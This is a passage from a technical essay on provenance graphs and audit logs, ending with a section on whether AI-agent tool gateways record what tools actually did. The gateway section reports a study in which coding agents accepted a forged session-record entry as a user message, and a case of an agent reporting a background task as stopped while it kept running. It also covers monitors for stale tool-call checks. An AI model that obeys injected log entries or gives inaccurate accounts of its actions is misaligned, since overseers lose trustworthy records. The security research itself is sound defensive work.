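If the requests are independent, only 100 of these 5,050 dependencies are real, and the other 4,950 are false. For *n* requests, the real share is 2/(*n* + 1), which falls from about 2% at 100 requests to about 0.2% at 1,000. Researchers call the growth in false dependencies "dependency explosion."

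A server that handles requests in parallel can create even more possible dependencies. If it reads all 100 requests before it writes any reply, every reply may depend on every request, which makes 10,000. Restarting the server reduces the number, because each new process begins without a history. Ten processes that each handle ten requests, one at a time, produce only 10 × 55 = 550. The problem therefore mainly affects long-running programs, such as servers, browsers and mail programs.

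Suppose the server also reads one file for each request, and reply 80 went to an unfamiliar address. The records include the number of bytes the server sent but not their contents. An investigator who traces the reply backwards gets 80 requests and 80 files. If the server read payroll.txt to answer request 12, which came from someone in the accounts department, the graph contains a path from payroll.txt to the unfamiliar address. The investigator may then report a leak that never happened, or suspect the person in accounts of helping.

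Here, the investigator could get the right answer by assuming that each reply belongs to the most recent request. Nothing in the graph shows that the server works this way, and many programs don't. Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013), in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, staged an attack in which a user clicked a link in a phishing email and Firefox downloaded a program that gave the attacker remote access. The resulting graph contained 225 Firefox connections, any of which could have been the source of the file. The most recent one before Firefox wrote the file was to Google. Firefox hands file writes to a separate thread, which may carry them out much later, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the write.

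Filtering can make a graph much smaller. On a machine that King and Chen had set up to attract intruders, 24 hours of logging produced about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from an altered login program left 9,825 events, and BackTracker's filters reduced these to 28. One filter ignores .bash_history, where the bash shell saves a user's past commands. Each new shell reads that file and therefore depends on all the earlier shells.

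King and Chen acknowledged that these are true dependencies and that ignoring such files can remove a vital link. In another attack that Lee and colleagues staged, the intruder edited .bash_history to remove traces of the attack, so the filter would have hidden the change.

Large graphs are hard to use without filters. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) notes that they can have more than a million links. It cites a survey in which technical managers who work with security monitoring products preferred about 10 to 100.

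### Splitting a process into units of work

BEEP, a system by Lee and colleagues, avoids most false dependencies by dividing a process into units that each handle one piece of work, such as a request or an email. This technique is called execution partitioning. In the server example, dividing the process correctly into 100 units would give exactly 100 dependencies.

Most long-running programs wait for something to happen, deal with it and wait again. Programmers write this as a loop, so one pass through the loop is a natural unit of work. Lee and colleagues found this structure in all the servers and desktop programs they surveyed. They report surveying 94 programs, but their table adds up to 99.

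BEEP works on finished programs and doesn't need their source code:

1. It runs the program on one to three typical tasks and records the loops and system calls.
2. It keeps the outermost loops, and those directly inside them, if they read input or produce output. Firefox has 25,564 loops, of which BEEP kept nine.
3. It looks for memory through which one unit passes work to another.
4. It modifies the program to make a special system call at each unit boundary and each handover, so that the ordinary audit system logs them.

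Handovers matter because a single request may pass through several units. In the Apache web server, one thread accepts a connection and puts its details in a queue, and another thread takes them out. If BEEP did not detect the queue, the graph would lose the link between the request and the reply.

But threads also share memory for reasons unrelated to any particular request. For instance, Apache's threads all update the same log buffer, and treating each update as a handover would connect nearly all the units again. BEEP therefore looks for instructions that use a different piece of memory in each unit, such as those that access the details of separate connections, and excludes any that use the same piece in several units of the same loop.

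In the phishing attack, the methods produced these graphs:

| Method | Processes | Files | Connections | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux audit | 51 | 15 | 251 | 354 |
| Splitting processes at each network read | 50 | 14 | 39 | 145 |
| BEEP | 10 | 2 | 6 | 23 |

BEEP's graph led back to the right web page and the right email. Splitting at network reads removed more than half the links, including one the investigator needed to trace the attack to the email, so a graph's size is a poor measure of its quality.

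In Lee and colleagues' larger test, someone used a laptop for 24 hours and the researchers traced the history of 100 randomly chosen files. BEEP's graphs were on average 13.5 times smaller than those from Linux audit. For 74 of the files, the graphs differed in size by more than a factor of ten, which shows that dependency explosion is common in ordinary use. The test doesn't show that BEEP kept every real cause of those files. The evidence that BEEP keeps real causes comes from three staged attacks, where the researchers knew what had happened.

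BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4%. It made the log 12% larger on average, but 37% larger for Firefox, which divides its work among many threads.

### When requests affect each other

Execution partitioning assumes that BEEP has found the right loops and all the important handovers. The loops seem fairly easy to find. Lee and colleagues repeated the training for five programs with much smaller sets of tasks, and BEEP found the same loops each time. For Apache, the smallest set ran only about a fifth of the program's instructions.

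The handovers are less certain because BEEP deliberately leaves out some shared memory. Lee and colleagues put caching in this group, along with memory management and statistics, and considered such dependencies uninteresting to an investigator. Leaving out a count of requests served is reasonable, but a cache can hold the data an investigator is looking for. Suppose request 12 makes the server read payroll.txt and keep a copy in memory, and reply 80 sends that copy to an outsider. The server doesn't read the file again, so the only link from payroll.txt to the reply runs through the cache, and BEEP would probably omit it. The crude graph with 5,050 dependencies would include it, among thousands of false ones.

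The cautious rule can therefore link an output to too many requests, and partitioning can miss a request that was involved. An investigator could use the smaller graph from partitioning to form an explanation, then check the larger graph for other possible explanations.

BEEP also needs the user to provide typical tasks for every program, and it cannot modify programs with deliberately obscured code. Several later systems reduced this preparation or divided the work differently. *Accurate, Low Cost and Instrumentation-Free* uses a model of each program to find units in Windows event logs, and leaves the program unchanged. *ProPatrol* (2018) also works without modifying programs. It divides a browser's activity by the web addresses the user entered, which is closer to how a person would describe a browsing session than dividing it by passes through a loop.

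Another system, MPI, relies on programmers to mark the variables and data structures that correspond to a task. *autoMPI* (Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, 2022) automates the marking.

### False unit boundaries

All these methods infer what a program is doing from the events it produces. *Validating the Integrity of Audit Logs Against Execution Repartitioning Attacks* (Yagemann, Noureddine and colleagues, 2021) showed that this inference fails if an attacker takes control of the program. The attacker can make the program produce events that look like the end of a unit, or delay the harmful part of the attack until a later unit. The graph then separates the attack from the request that started it, and may attach the attack to an innocent person's request.

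Tamper-evident logs don't prevent a false division into units, because the program did produce the events and nobody changed the log afterwards. The log can even be an accurate and complete list of system calls.

Yagemann and colleagues built a defence called MARSARA, which compares the log with a second record that the program cannot alter. Many modern processors can record which way a program goes at each branch in its code, and the kernel can keep that record out of the program's reach. MARSARA works in three stages:

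1. Before use, it builds a model of which parts of the program can produce which events, and in what order.
2. While the program runs, it collects the processor's record alongside the ordinary log.
3. During an investigation, it compares the two with the model and ignores events that don't fit when it decides where units begin and end.

If MARSARA wrongly rejects a genuine boundary, two units merge, which brings back some false dependencies but keeps the real ones. This is usually the better mistake for an investigator, because extra dependencies are easier to deal with than missing ones.

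Yagemann and colleagues tested it on 14 programs in normal use, so every warning was a false alarm. The highest false alarm rate was 2.82% of events, for the caching program Memcached. They treat this as the upper limit on the false dependencies that are reintroduced, so a graph that should have 1,000 links might have as many as 1,028.

That limit may be too optimistic, because the percentage counts events, not dependencies. Most events don't mark a boundary. If false alarms fell mainly on the events that do, a few false alarms could merge many units.

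The slowdown averaged 8.7% compared with ordinary Linux auditing and reached 17% for one small web server. MARSARA kept the whole attack together in each of three staged intrusions for which the earlier method had given wrong results. In one, the merged unit contained both the attacker's address and the innocent visitor's, so the investigator would still have had to decide between them. The method for building MARSARA's model doesn't scale to very complicated programs such as browsers, where dependency explosion can be particularly bad.

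### Recording at a different level

A provenance system can take its events from security hooks inside the kernel instead of from system calls, as CamFlow (Thomas Pasquier and others, 2017) does. Its graph then doesn't depend on pathnames, but it misses any data flow that has no hook. A failed read could also add a link to the graph even though no data moved, unless the system checks whether each read succeeded.

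Hooks make individual links more reliable, but they don't solve dependency explosion. For the server in the example, they would record the same 100 reads and 100 writes by the same process, so the rule would still give 5,050 possible dependencies.

Recording function calls gives information from inside the process. A function is a named piece of a program that does a particular job, such as checking a password. Most function calls never involve the kernel. Peisert, Bishop and colleagues recorded function calls to find where a program had departed from its normal behavior (*Analysis of Computer Intrusions Using Sequences of Function Calls*, 2007).

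In their first experiment, they removed the password check from su, a program that lets one user act as another, and compared short sequences of function calls from the altered version with those from the original. They found 46 four-call sequences that appeared only in the altered version. There were 93 such six-call sequences, which they considered a lot for a person to examine. They recommended sequences of no more than ten calls.

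The comparison can also show that an expected call is missing and give an investigator a starting point. BackTracker needs a suspicious file or process to start tracing from, and Peisert and colleagues point out that an analyst may not have one if the investigation begins long after the intrusion.

Function calls might help with dependency explosion too. If the server calls one function at the start of each request, the trace shows where each unit begins, without guessing from system calls. But function names alone wouldn't show whether data from request 12 reached reply 80. That would require the arguments and return values, or a record of how data moved through memory.

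In Peisert and colleagues' experiments, logging every function call produced 20 to 200 times as much data as logging only system calls, which made up 0.5% to 5% of the recorded calls. The laptop in BEEP's test generated roughly 600 megabytes of ordinary audit records in a day. At the same ratio, logging function calls would produce between 12 and 120 gigabytes, although the two systems' records aren't directly comparable. An analyst would not have to read all of this, because the comparison picks out the unusual sequences.

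### Searching large graphs

Much recent work accepts a graph with too many links and tries to search it better. *ProGQL* (2025), which presents a query system for provenance graphs, says that existing techniques are still prone to dependency explosion because they infer dependencies mainly from the order of events. *SherAgent* (2026) compares several investigation systems and finds that they keep many irrelevant nodes even when they reconstruct the complete attack.

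*SherAgent* proposes tracing attacks backwards in repeated steps, with a large language model helping to choose what to look for and what to discard. Such a model can use clues that a simple rule about time ignores, such as an unusual file name. But *SherAgent* warns that a language model without enough investigative knowledge misses attacks and flags harmless activity. An attacker who knows how a filter works can also try to look ordinary. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, made a similar point about earlier filtering algorithms, which an attacker could evade by waiting a long time or adding intermediate steps.

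The survey concluded that such algorithms can only reduce the problem and that the fundamental remedy is to collect more detailed data. This still seems right. A good search might rank request 80 first among the 80 candidates for the suspicious reply, but the ranking is only an informed guess if the log doesn't show which request the server was working on.

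## What records can show about purpose

Even a log that tied every reply to the right request would not show why somebody sent the request. An investigator may want to know the operation, the activity, the principal or the purpose. The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf a program acts. Suppose Alice corrects a figure in report.txt and saves the file:

| What the reader wants | Answer in this case | Evidence for the answer |
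|---|---|---|
| Operation | A process renamed report.tmp to report.txt | The record of the call |
| Activity | Saving a document | Several records, plus knowledge of how the editor works |
| Principal | Alice | The login identifier, if nobody else was using her session or misleading her programs |
| Purpose | Correcting a wrong figure | Mostly evidence outside the trail, such as Alice's own account |

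### One activity, many calls

Many editors save a document by writing a temporary file and renaming it over the original, so that a crash halfway through doesn't leave a damaged document:

1. The editor creates report.tmp.
2. It writes the new text to report.tmp.
3. It closes report.tmp.
4. It renames report.tmp to report.txt, which replaces the old file.

None of these calls is specific to saving a document. A program that installs an update can make the same four calls, and so can an intruder's script that replaces a configuration file. Someone who searches the log for writes to report.txt will find none, because the editor wrote to report.tmp.

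Other editors save differently. *Generation of Application Level Audit Data via Library Interposition* (Kuperman and Spafford, 1999) includes a trace of the editor Vim 5.1 saving a three-line file called foo. Vim copied the old text to a backup, emptied foo, wrote the new text into it and deleted the backup. This took 18 system calls, not counting a message to the screen, and none was a rename. An analyst who recognized saves by their final rename would miss this one.

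The old and new versions of foo were both 46 bytes long. Linux audit records the length of a write but not the text, so its records of this save would not show whether the user had changed anything.

### One call, opposite purposes

Suppose Alice deletes payroll.txt. The audit record is the same whether she does it because her company told her to remove old salary data or because she wants to keep the file from an auditor who arrives the next day.

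The general argument has two premises and a conclusion that follows in two steps:

1. The system calls, together with the kernel's data about the processes and files involved, determine the audit trail.
2. Two histories in which people have different purposes can contain the same calls and the same kernel data.
3. Therefore, the two histories can produce the same trail.
4. Therefore, the trail alone cannot always settle what somebody's purpose was.

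The first premise is slightly too strong, because a race condition can make a record wrong and a full buffer can cause a record to be lost. But these faults depend on timing and load, so they don't add information about anyone's purpose.

People with different purposes can easily leave the same record of a single call, but they are less likely to leave the same trail over a week. Someone who deletes a file to destroy evidence may also look for other copies or try to delete the log, which someone following an instruction probably wouldn't do. Still, some long trails do match. Alice might read a list of customers to prepare for a meeting, or to memorize the names for a competitor. If she passes the names on over lunch, the records can be the same in both cases because everything that distinguishes them happens away from the computer.

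The argument needs only some pairs of matching histories, so it doesn't show that purpose is unclear in every investigation. The usual reply is that context can make one purpose far more probable than another. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new records on the odds that an act was hostile:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the records if hostile ÷ probability of the records if innocent)

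Somebody or something deleted the web-server log at three in the morning. Suppose one in 100 such deletions is hostile, so the odds that this one was hostile are 1 to 99. Earlier records show that the deletion came from an interactive login, not from the task scheduler. If that is true of 80% of hostile deletions and 2% of innocent ones, it is 40 times as common among hostile deletions. The odds that this deletion was hostile then rise to 40 to 99, a probability of about 29%.

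Further records show that the same session tried to delete the log of user logins. Suppose such an attempt accompanies 50% of hostile deletions from interactive logins and 2.5% of innocent ones. The odds that the deletion was hostile then rise to 800 to 99, a probability of about 89%.

This reply shows that an audit trail can be strong evidence of purpose, often strong enough to justify locking an account, but it doesn't refute the argument. About one in nine sessions like this one would still be innocent, and the percentages came from experience with other cases, not from the trail. An intruder can also choose actions that innocent people commonly take. If the records are equally probable whether the user is an intruder or innocent, the ratio is 1 and the investigator learns nothing about purpose from them.

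### Who asked for the operation

The login identifier (`auid`) in a Linux audit record helps identify the principal, because it stays the same when a user switches to another account and every process that descends from the login inherits it. *Host-Based Misuse Detection and Conventional Operating Systems' Audit Data Collection* (Price, 1997) describes similar identifiers in Solaris and in UNICOS, Cray's version of Unix.

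The login identifier shows which login a process came from. It doesn't show that the person who logged in asked for a particular operation. Programs do many things that the user didn't request, as Vim did when it deleted its backup. Price notes that system-call records make it difficult to distinguish what a user requested from what a program did for the user.

A server acts for remote clients, but its login identifier doesn't show who they are. A web server that starts with the machine normally does so without a login, so its login identifier is unset. If Alice starts the server directly from her own session, it inherits her identifier and keeps it while answering requests from strangers. A reader who takes the identifier for the principal would attribute all those requests to Alice.

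Windows NT had a partial remedy. A server could temporarily take on a client's identity, which Windows calls impersonation. Price found that audit records had fields for both the process's own user and the impersonated client. The second field is useful only if the server uses impersonation.

Identifying the principal is harder still when someone has misled the program. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Suppose a print service can read every file on the machine. Bob isn't allowed to read payroll.txt, but he asks the service to print it, and the service fails to check his permissions. As with the daemon nscd, the record of the read names only the service, so an investigator needs Bob's request to discover his part.

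The programs that Alice runs can be confused deputies too. If she opens a malicious attachment, it may delete files with her permissions and under her login identifier. The record of a deletion could have the same login identifier whether Alice chose to delete the file, her editor deleted it during automatic cleanup, or a stranger tricked her into opening an attachment that deleted it.

### What intrusion detectors needed from the trail

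Price studied the shortage of useful audit data by comparing what intrusion detectors needed with what operating systems recorded. She examined five systems for detecting misuse and combined the fields each used to describe an event. All five used the current and acting user identities, but only two used the identity from the original login. She then looked at the manuals for five operating systems: HP-UX, OpenVMS, Solaris, UNICOS and Windows NT.

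None of the five operating systems recorded everything the detectors needed. Solaris, for example, recorded system calls but not the commands that users typed. Solaris, HP-UX and UNICOS recorded users' ID numbers but not their names, so a detector had to look up which name currently belonged to a number on the operating system. None of the five recorded whether a program was a shell script, so two of the detectors opened the program file to find out.

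The comparison shows that there were gaps, but not their size. The manuals were too incomplete for Price to determine everything each operating system could record. The detectors' developers had also designed their systems around the limited data available, so the fields they used probably understate what they would have wanted. Even so, the combined list has no field for purpose.

Some developers wanted applications to write their own audit records, because a program has more information about its activity than the kernel does. An editor could record "saved report.txt" instead of a series of writes and renames. All five operating systems allowed this, but few programs did it. HP-UX and Solaris each had about a dozen that did, generally not including editors, command shells or mail programs.

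HP-UX also allowed some trusted programs to switch off system-call auditing for their own actions, leaving only the programs' own descriptions of those actions in the log. This made the log smaller and easier to read, but Price considered it risky. If an attacker took over the program that changes passwords, the log might contain a clear but false description of what the program had done, with no system-call records to check it against.

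### Recording calls inside the program

Kuperman and Spafford wanted more application-level data without waiting for programmers to add it. Most programs use shared libraries, which are collections of functions that many programs load when they run. On Linux and Solaris, a user can set an environment variable that makes a program look in an additional library first. Their library intercepted functions as follows:

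1. The program calls a function such as `strcpy`, which copies text from one place in memory to another.
2. The version in the additional library runs instead of the original.
3. It records the call and some information about the process, including the original login name and the command line.
4. It calls the original function and returns the result to the program.

This method needs neither the program's source code nor changes to it, and it can reveal activity that involves no system call. For instance, `crypt` scrambles a password so that a program can compare it with a stored version. It does this entirely in the program's memory, so the kernel has nothing to record. A log entry for `crypt` would suggest that the program was checking or setting a password.

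The prototype looked for unsafe programming practices, such as copying text without checking its length. Kuperman and Spafford used it on a Red Hat 5.2 machine and found previously unreported race conditions in Vim and in `cp`, the standard copying program. Vim had the kind of binding flaw Bishop and Dilger described, because it wrote a file and then changed the permissions of whatever file then had that name.

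The experiment succeeded in finding programming errors but did little to identify what users were doing. A program may call `strcpy` while saving a document, sending mail or displaying a menu, so someone still has to work out the user's activity from a series of function calls, much as with system calls.

*Detecting Attacks That Exploit Application-Logic Errors* notes that the method also can't intercept functions in a statically linked program, which carries its own copies of them. An intruder could therefore avoid the log by using such a program.

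A later version was designed to supplement kernel auditing. In *Audlib*, Kuperman and Spafford (2010) tested it on a web server and reported two to four times the throughput of Linux audit and less than half the overhead of Solaris auditing.

### Joining application logs to system records

Many programs already write logs that describe their work in terms people understand, such as a request for a web page or a failed login. Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues (2020), in *OmegaLog*, combined these messages with Linux audit records. Their system works in three stages:

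1. Before a program runs, OmegaLog analyzes its code to find the log messages it can write and the orders in which they can appear.
2. While the program runs, a kernel module attaches the process number, the thread number and the time to each message, then stores the message with the system-call records.
3. During an investigation, OmegaLog matches the messages against the possible orders, uses them to divide the process into units of work, and adds them to the provenance graph.

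In one test case, an attacker used a form on a shopping website to make the database return passwords. The database's log contained the suspicious query but not the attacker's address. The web server's log didn't contain the query, because the attacker had sent it in a part of the request that the server doesn't log. System-call records linked the web server to the database, but they gave thousands of possible sources for the query. OmegaLog traced the query to the vulnerable form and the attacker's address.

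In this attack, the website was a confused deputy that used its own permission to query the database on the attacker's behalf. Showing this required both the application messages, which contained the content of the request, and the system-call records, which contained the connections between programs.

OmegaLog depends on programs writing useful log messages. Hassan and colleagues examined 79 long-running programs and found that 15 logged nothing useful about individual pieces of work. Twelve of these were among the 17 desktop programs in the survey, and none of the four PDF readers logged the opening of a file. OmegaLog is therefore better suited to servers than to investigating what somebody did on a desktop computer. Another 17 programs wrote the necessary messages only at their most detailed logging level, which administrators often leave off.

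In tests on 18 programs, OmegaLog recovered the text of at least 95% of the log statements in 12 of them, but only 64% in the database PostgreSQL and 31% in the download program wget. It can often work around missing messages. Programs that log each piece of work ran 4% slower on average with OmegaLog than with the same application logs and Linux audit running separately.

The kernel module provides reliable evidence of which process wrote a message, but the program supplies the text. Hassan and colleagues assume that no attacker has taken control of the program's execution. If one had, the program could log a harmless request while carrying out a different one. Malicious software may also write no messages at all, in which case OmegaLog treats its whole run as a single unit of work.

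In another test case, an administrator had misconfigured a file server, so users could download confidential files. OmegaLog linked the download of one such file to a network address and a user name. Hassan and colleagues call this a theft and attribute it to a set of user credentials, which is more careful than attributing it to a person. But even a correct application log doesn't establish theft here, because an employee who assumed that the server offered only permitted files could have left the same entries.

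### Inferring activity from context

When no application has described what it was doing, an investigator can try to recognize the activity from the pattern of system calls. *WATSON* (Zeng, Chua and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a Linux audit record in which process 30204 reads 25 bytes from descriptor 3, with "junzeng" as the login identifier. The read could be part of compiling a program, making a backup or stealing data.

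WATSON infers what an event means from the events that usually occur with it. For example, when a programmer compiles two source files, the file names differ but the same series of tools processes each one, which suggests that reading each file is part of the same kind of activity. WATSON then joins connected operations into "behaviors" and groups the behaviors that appear to have similar meanings.

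A human analyst examines one representative of each group and decides what it is. *WATSON* reports high accuracy on harmless and malicious behaviors and a reduction in analysts' workload of two orders of magnitude, which would turn 10,000 behaviors into roughly 100 to examine. But an analyst who misjudges the representative and applies the same label to the whole group repeats the mistake for every behavior in it.

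Accuracy in such a test means that the system's groups match the categories people gave the test behaviors, not that the system has discovered anyone's purpose. Suppose processes in Alice's session copy secret.txt into a software project and upload the project to an outside server. "Upload of a confidential file" may be a correct label. Alice may have stolen the file, included it by mistake or had permission to share it, or malicious software may have uploaded it. The label "data theft" would add a claim about purpose that the system calls don't establish. Because WATSON groups behaviors by what their records have in common, it would tend to put a theft and an authorized upload in the same group if both followed the same steps.

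## Whether a tool gateway records the action that was carried out

A tool gateway, a program between an AI agent and its tools, logs a request that a separate program carries out. The log entry may therefore misdescribe the action or omit most of its effects. Gateway logs do need less interpretation than system-call records because their entries name operations such as sending a file, while WATSON has to interpret a series of system calls to recognize that a process has uploaded one.

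### From a request to a log entry

A language model produces text, so it can't open a file or send a message by itself. An AI agent combines a model with ordinary software that carries out the actions the model requests. Each request is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a public standard for offering tools to models, and a program that offers them this way is an MCP server.

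Suppose Alice asks an agent to send report.txt to Bob:

1. The agent's software gives the model Alice's request and a list of the available tools.
2. The model writes a call to the tool `send_file`, with the file's path and Bob's address.
3. The agent's software sends the call to the gateway, which logs it and forwards it to the MCP server.
4. The server sends the file and returns a result.
5. The gateway logs the result and passes it back to the agent.

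The finished log entry might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:10 |
| Session | s-204 |
| Tool | `send_file` |
| Arguments | path: /tmp/work/report.txt, to: bob@example.com |
| Policy decision | Allowed |
| Result | Sent, no error |

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares tool calls to system calls, since both give a program a fixed interface to files, networks and other resources. But the kernel writes the operating system's audit trail, whereas an agent writes its own record of a session. Li and colleagues put a forged entry in that record, and when the session resumed, all three coding agents they tested accepted the entry as a message from the user. A gateway's log is better evidence than the agent's own record, provided that the agent can't write to the log.

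The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation recommends that the agent's side log tool use "for audit purposes", but its page on tools doesn't list what the log should contain. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends gateways that log every tool call. *SMCP* (2026), a proposed secure version of the protocol, would add a digital signature to each log entry and an identifier that connects related calls. The signature would help detect later changes to the entry, but it wouldn't show that the tool did what the entry describes.

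The sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) protects private information by replacing the arguments and output with hashes, which are short values computed from the data. An investigator can't read a file name such as report.txt from the log, but can check a copy of the arguments from elsewhere against the hash.

Even a detailed log may be hard to use. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's account of agents in regulated finance, describes an audit that began with one applicant's case number. Logs of the tool calls existed, but auditors couldn't reliably find the calls that led to the decision on that applicant. The developers solved this by requiring every call to include the case number, which meant changing older tools to accept it.

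### Why the arguments cannot change on the way

Watson's wrappers logged false names because a program could change an argument in its own memory after the wrapper had copied it. A gateway receives the whole call as a message, much as a kernel built around message passing would. Once the gateway has the message, the agent can no longer change it. The case for trusting the log entry runs like this:

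1. The gateway forwards exactly the bytes it logged.
2. The tool receives no instructions by any other route.
3. The tool's action depends on those bytes alone.
4. Therefore, if the tool acts, the entry identifies what it does.

If the gateway forwards the same bytes it logs, the literal arguments can't change between the log and the tool, however long the tool takes, which rules out a syntactic race. But developers can easily break this condition by accident. A gateway that combines several servers may have two that offer a tool called `search`, and the Model Context Protocol documentation suggests putting a server identifier in front of each tool's name to tell them apart. The gateway then has to remove that identifier before forwarding the call, so it no longer forwards exactly what it received. This is harmless if the log shows which server received the call.

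A more serious problem arises if the gateway and the server read different copies of a value. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* includes a sample request with the tool's name in both the message body and a header, a labelled line before the body. Some arguments can also appear in headers, so that a proxy can route requests without reading the body. If a gateway logged the name in the header and the server used the one in the body, a request with two different names would produce a false log entry unless the gateway or the server rejected it.

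The gateway and the tool can also interpret the same message body differently. MCP messages use JSON, a text format that pairs names with values, and programs differ in how they handle a name that occurs twice. If a call gives `path` first as notes.txt and then as payroll.txt, the gateway might log the first value while the tool uses the second. As with a double fetch, the mistake is assuming that two readings will match, but here they can differ even if nobody changes the data between them. Storing the original message along with the gateway's interpretation would at least let an investigator see both values.

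The tool might also receive instructions that bypass the gateway. A scheduled job that can reach the MCP server directly can make it send files without creating a gateway entry. The job might also change the server's settings, so that a later call from the agent does something different from what its arguments suggest.

A log of requests also doesn't show which ones succeeded. Suppose the server sends report.txt to Bob but the connection fails before the result reaches the gateway. The log shows an error, the agent tries again, and Bob receives the file twice. An investigator who counts only successful entries would conclude that he received it once.

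Results can also mislead, because the tool itself reports what it did. Li and colleagues found that a coding agent could report a background task as stopped while its process kept running. The task's identifier referred to a wrapper around the process rather than the process itself.

### Arguments that work like pointers

The hardest premise to satisfy is that the tool acts only on the logged bytes. Many arguments refer to data stored elsewhere, like the pointers in system calls. The path /tmp/work/report.txt can't change after the gateway has logged it, but another process can replace the file before the server reads it. Bob then receives the new contents, and the log entry is the same as if the file had not been replaced.

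This resembles the semantic race in which descriptor 7 came to refer to a different socket. The entry is accurate as a record that the agent asked the tool to send whatever was at that path, but misleading as evidence of what Bob received.

| Argument in the log | What can change before the tool uses it | What the tool could return for the log |
|---|---|---|
| File path | The file's contents, or which file has that path | A hash of the bytes it read |
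| Web address | The page at that address | A saved copy of the page |
| Record number | The values in the record | The record's version and the values used |
| Shopping basket identifier | The items in the basket | The items ordered and their prices |
| Position on the screen | The button at that position | The label of the button it clicked |

The Model Context Protocol documentation gives the example of a shopping basket. One tool creates the basket and returns an identifier, which the model includes in later calls. The server looks up the basket's contents each time. A log entry for an order of basket b-17 therefore doesn't show what the agent bought.

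The investigator can try to work this out from earlier calls that added or removed items, just as one might search back for the `open` call that gave a process its descriptor. This works only if every change to the basket went through the gateway. If Alice also added an item on the shop's website, the reconstruction will be wrong.

A July 2026 change to the standard probably makes such searches easier. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the new version removes sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls has to use explicit identifiers. These appear in the log as ordinary arguments. Previously, a server could use the session to keep track of a basket without naming it in each call.

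The extra results in the table would help more, because they record what the tool used when it acted. They still depend on the tool reporting accurately and hashing the same bytes it sends. A file tool that read the file once to hash it and again to send it would reintroduce the double fetch problem.

### Stale checks between tool calls

Agents often use one call to check something and another to act on it. Suppose an agent reads Bob's calendar, finds that he is free at three and books a meeting. If someone else books that hour between the two calls, the agent acts on outdated information.

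Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test environment in which agents handle banking, travel, messaging and office work. Removing attack tasks and tasks with fewer than two tool calls left 66. They examined the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand, and labelled the task vulnerable if a later call assumed that something an earlier call had read hadn't changed. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable.

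They tested three mitigations, using the language model GPT-4o:

- Prompt rewriting changes the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring watches for risky pairs of calls. GPT-4o labelled the pairs in advance from the tools' descriptions, and the monitor stops the agent when it reaches one. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the correct sequences and 14% in the sequences that the agent actually planned.
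- Tool fusing combines a risky pair into one tool, so that the model doesn't have to think between the two steps. In the messaging environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three together, the share of executed sequences containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight to about five, so the result could have changed considerably if a few tasks had turned out differently.

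The starting figure of 12% is also puzzling, because 55 of the 66 plans, or 83%, were vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference. The 12% may count only the cases the monitor detected, since eight is about 14% of 55 and 12% of 66. In that case, both figures would omit most of the vulnerable sequences, and the fall might partly reflect the monitor detecting fewer of them.

An agent that operates a web browser looks at a page, spends several seconds choosing an action and then carries it out, by which time the page may have changed. In a later study, *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built for the study and five real websites. The pages changed in one of three ways: the layout moved, a value such as a price changed, or something such as a one-time code expired.

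All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change, and seven failed on all three. The three that handled layout changes selected named parts of the page instead of positions on the screen. Selecting by name didn't help when the price changed, because the button was still the right one.

Telling an agent to watch for changes made no measurable difference. A program that checked the page immediately before each action prevented the failure in all 14 cases, although Jiang and colleagues tested it on only one agent. The check left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning.

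Watson's results suggest caution about relying on a shorter gap. But his attacker's program made the system call itself, so the attacker could tell roughly when to change the argument. An attacker who controls a web page normally can't tell when an agent will finish planning, so shortening the gap probably gives more protection here.

### Consequences for the log

Both studies measured actions based on outdated checks. Neither tested whether a log was false, and in all of these failures every log entry could be correct. In the calendar example, the log would show that Bob was free when the agent checked and that the agent then booked the meeting. A reader would be wrong to infer that he was still free when the agent booked it.

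The log can become false if it describes an action using information from the earlier check. Jiang and colleagues define the fault as the same action applying to a different target when the agent carries it out. Suppose an agent decides to click "Continue reading", and a subscription button appears in the same place before the click. A log entry that gives only the screen position is accurate but not very informative, and adding the label "Continue reading" would make it false. It would be safer to log the label the agent saw and the label at the moment of the click as separate fields.

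Tool fusing also reduces what the log records. Separate calls leave two entries, and their times show how long the agent waited between checking and acting. A fused tool leaves one entry, and if it returns only the final result, the log no longer shows what the check found. A developer who fuses tools should therefore make the new tool return the results of both the check and the action.

### One call to run the test suite

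Programmers keep a collection of automated tests, called a test suite, to check that their software still works. Suppose Alice asks a coding agent to run the test suite, and the agent calls a shell tool, which can run any command that a user could type. The gateway logs the command `make test`, followed 48 seconds later by the result "212 tests passed". The standard program `make` reads a file called Makefile to find out what to run. During those 48 seconds, the following might happen:

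| Effect | What the gateway's entry shows |
|---|---|
| The shell starts `make`, which starts a compiler and a test program | The command `make test` |
| The compiler replaces 40 program files | Nothing, unless the compiler lists them in its output |
| The test program downloads a missing software package | Perhaps a line of output, if the program prints one |
| A test creates a database and deletes it again | Nothing |
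| Another test starts a web server and doesn't stop it | A successful result, although the server is still running |

The gateway's log lists every tool call but leaves out much of what those calls did. System-call auditing could record the new processes, opened files and connections, but not the indirect effects that the kernel's hooks do not capture.

The command is also a kind of pointer, because `make test` runs whatever the Makefile specifies at the time. If someone changes the Makefile so that `make test` also uploads the source code, the next log entry will still read `make test`. The investigator would need the version of the Makefile that `make` used, and the gateway's log contains it only if the agent read or wrote that version through a logged call.

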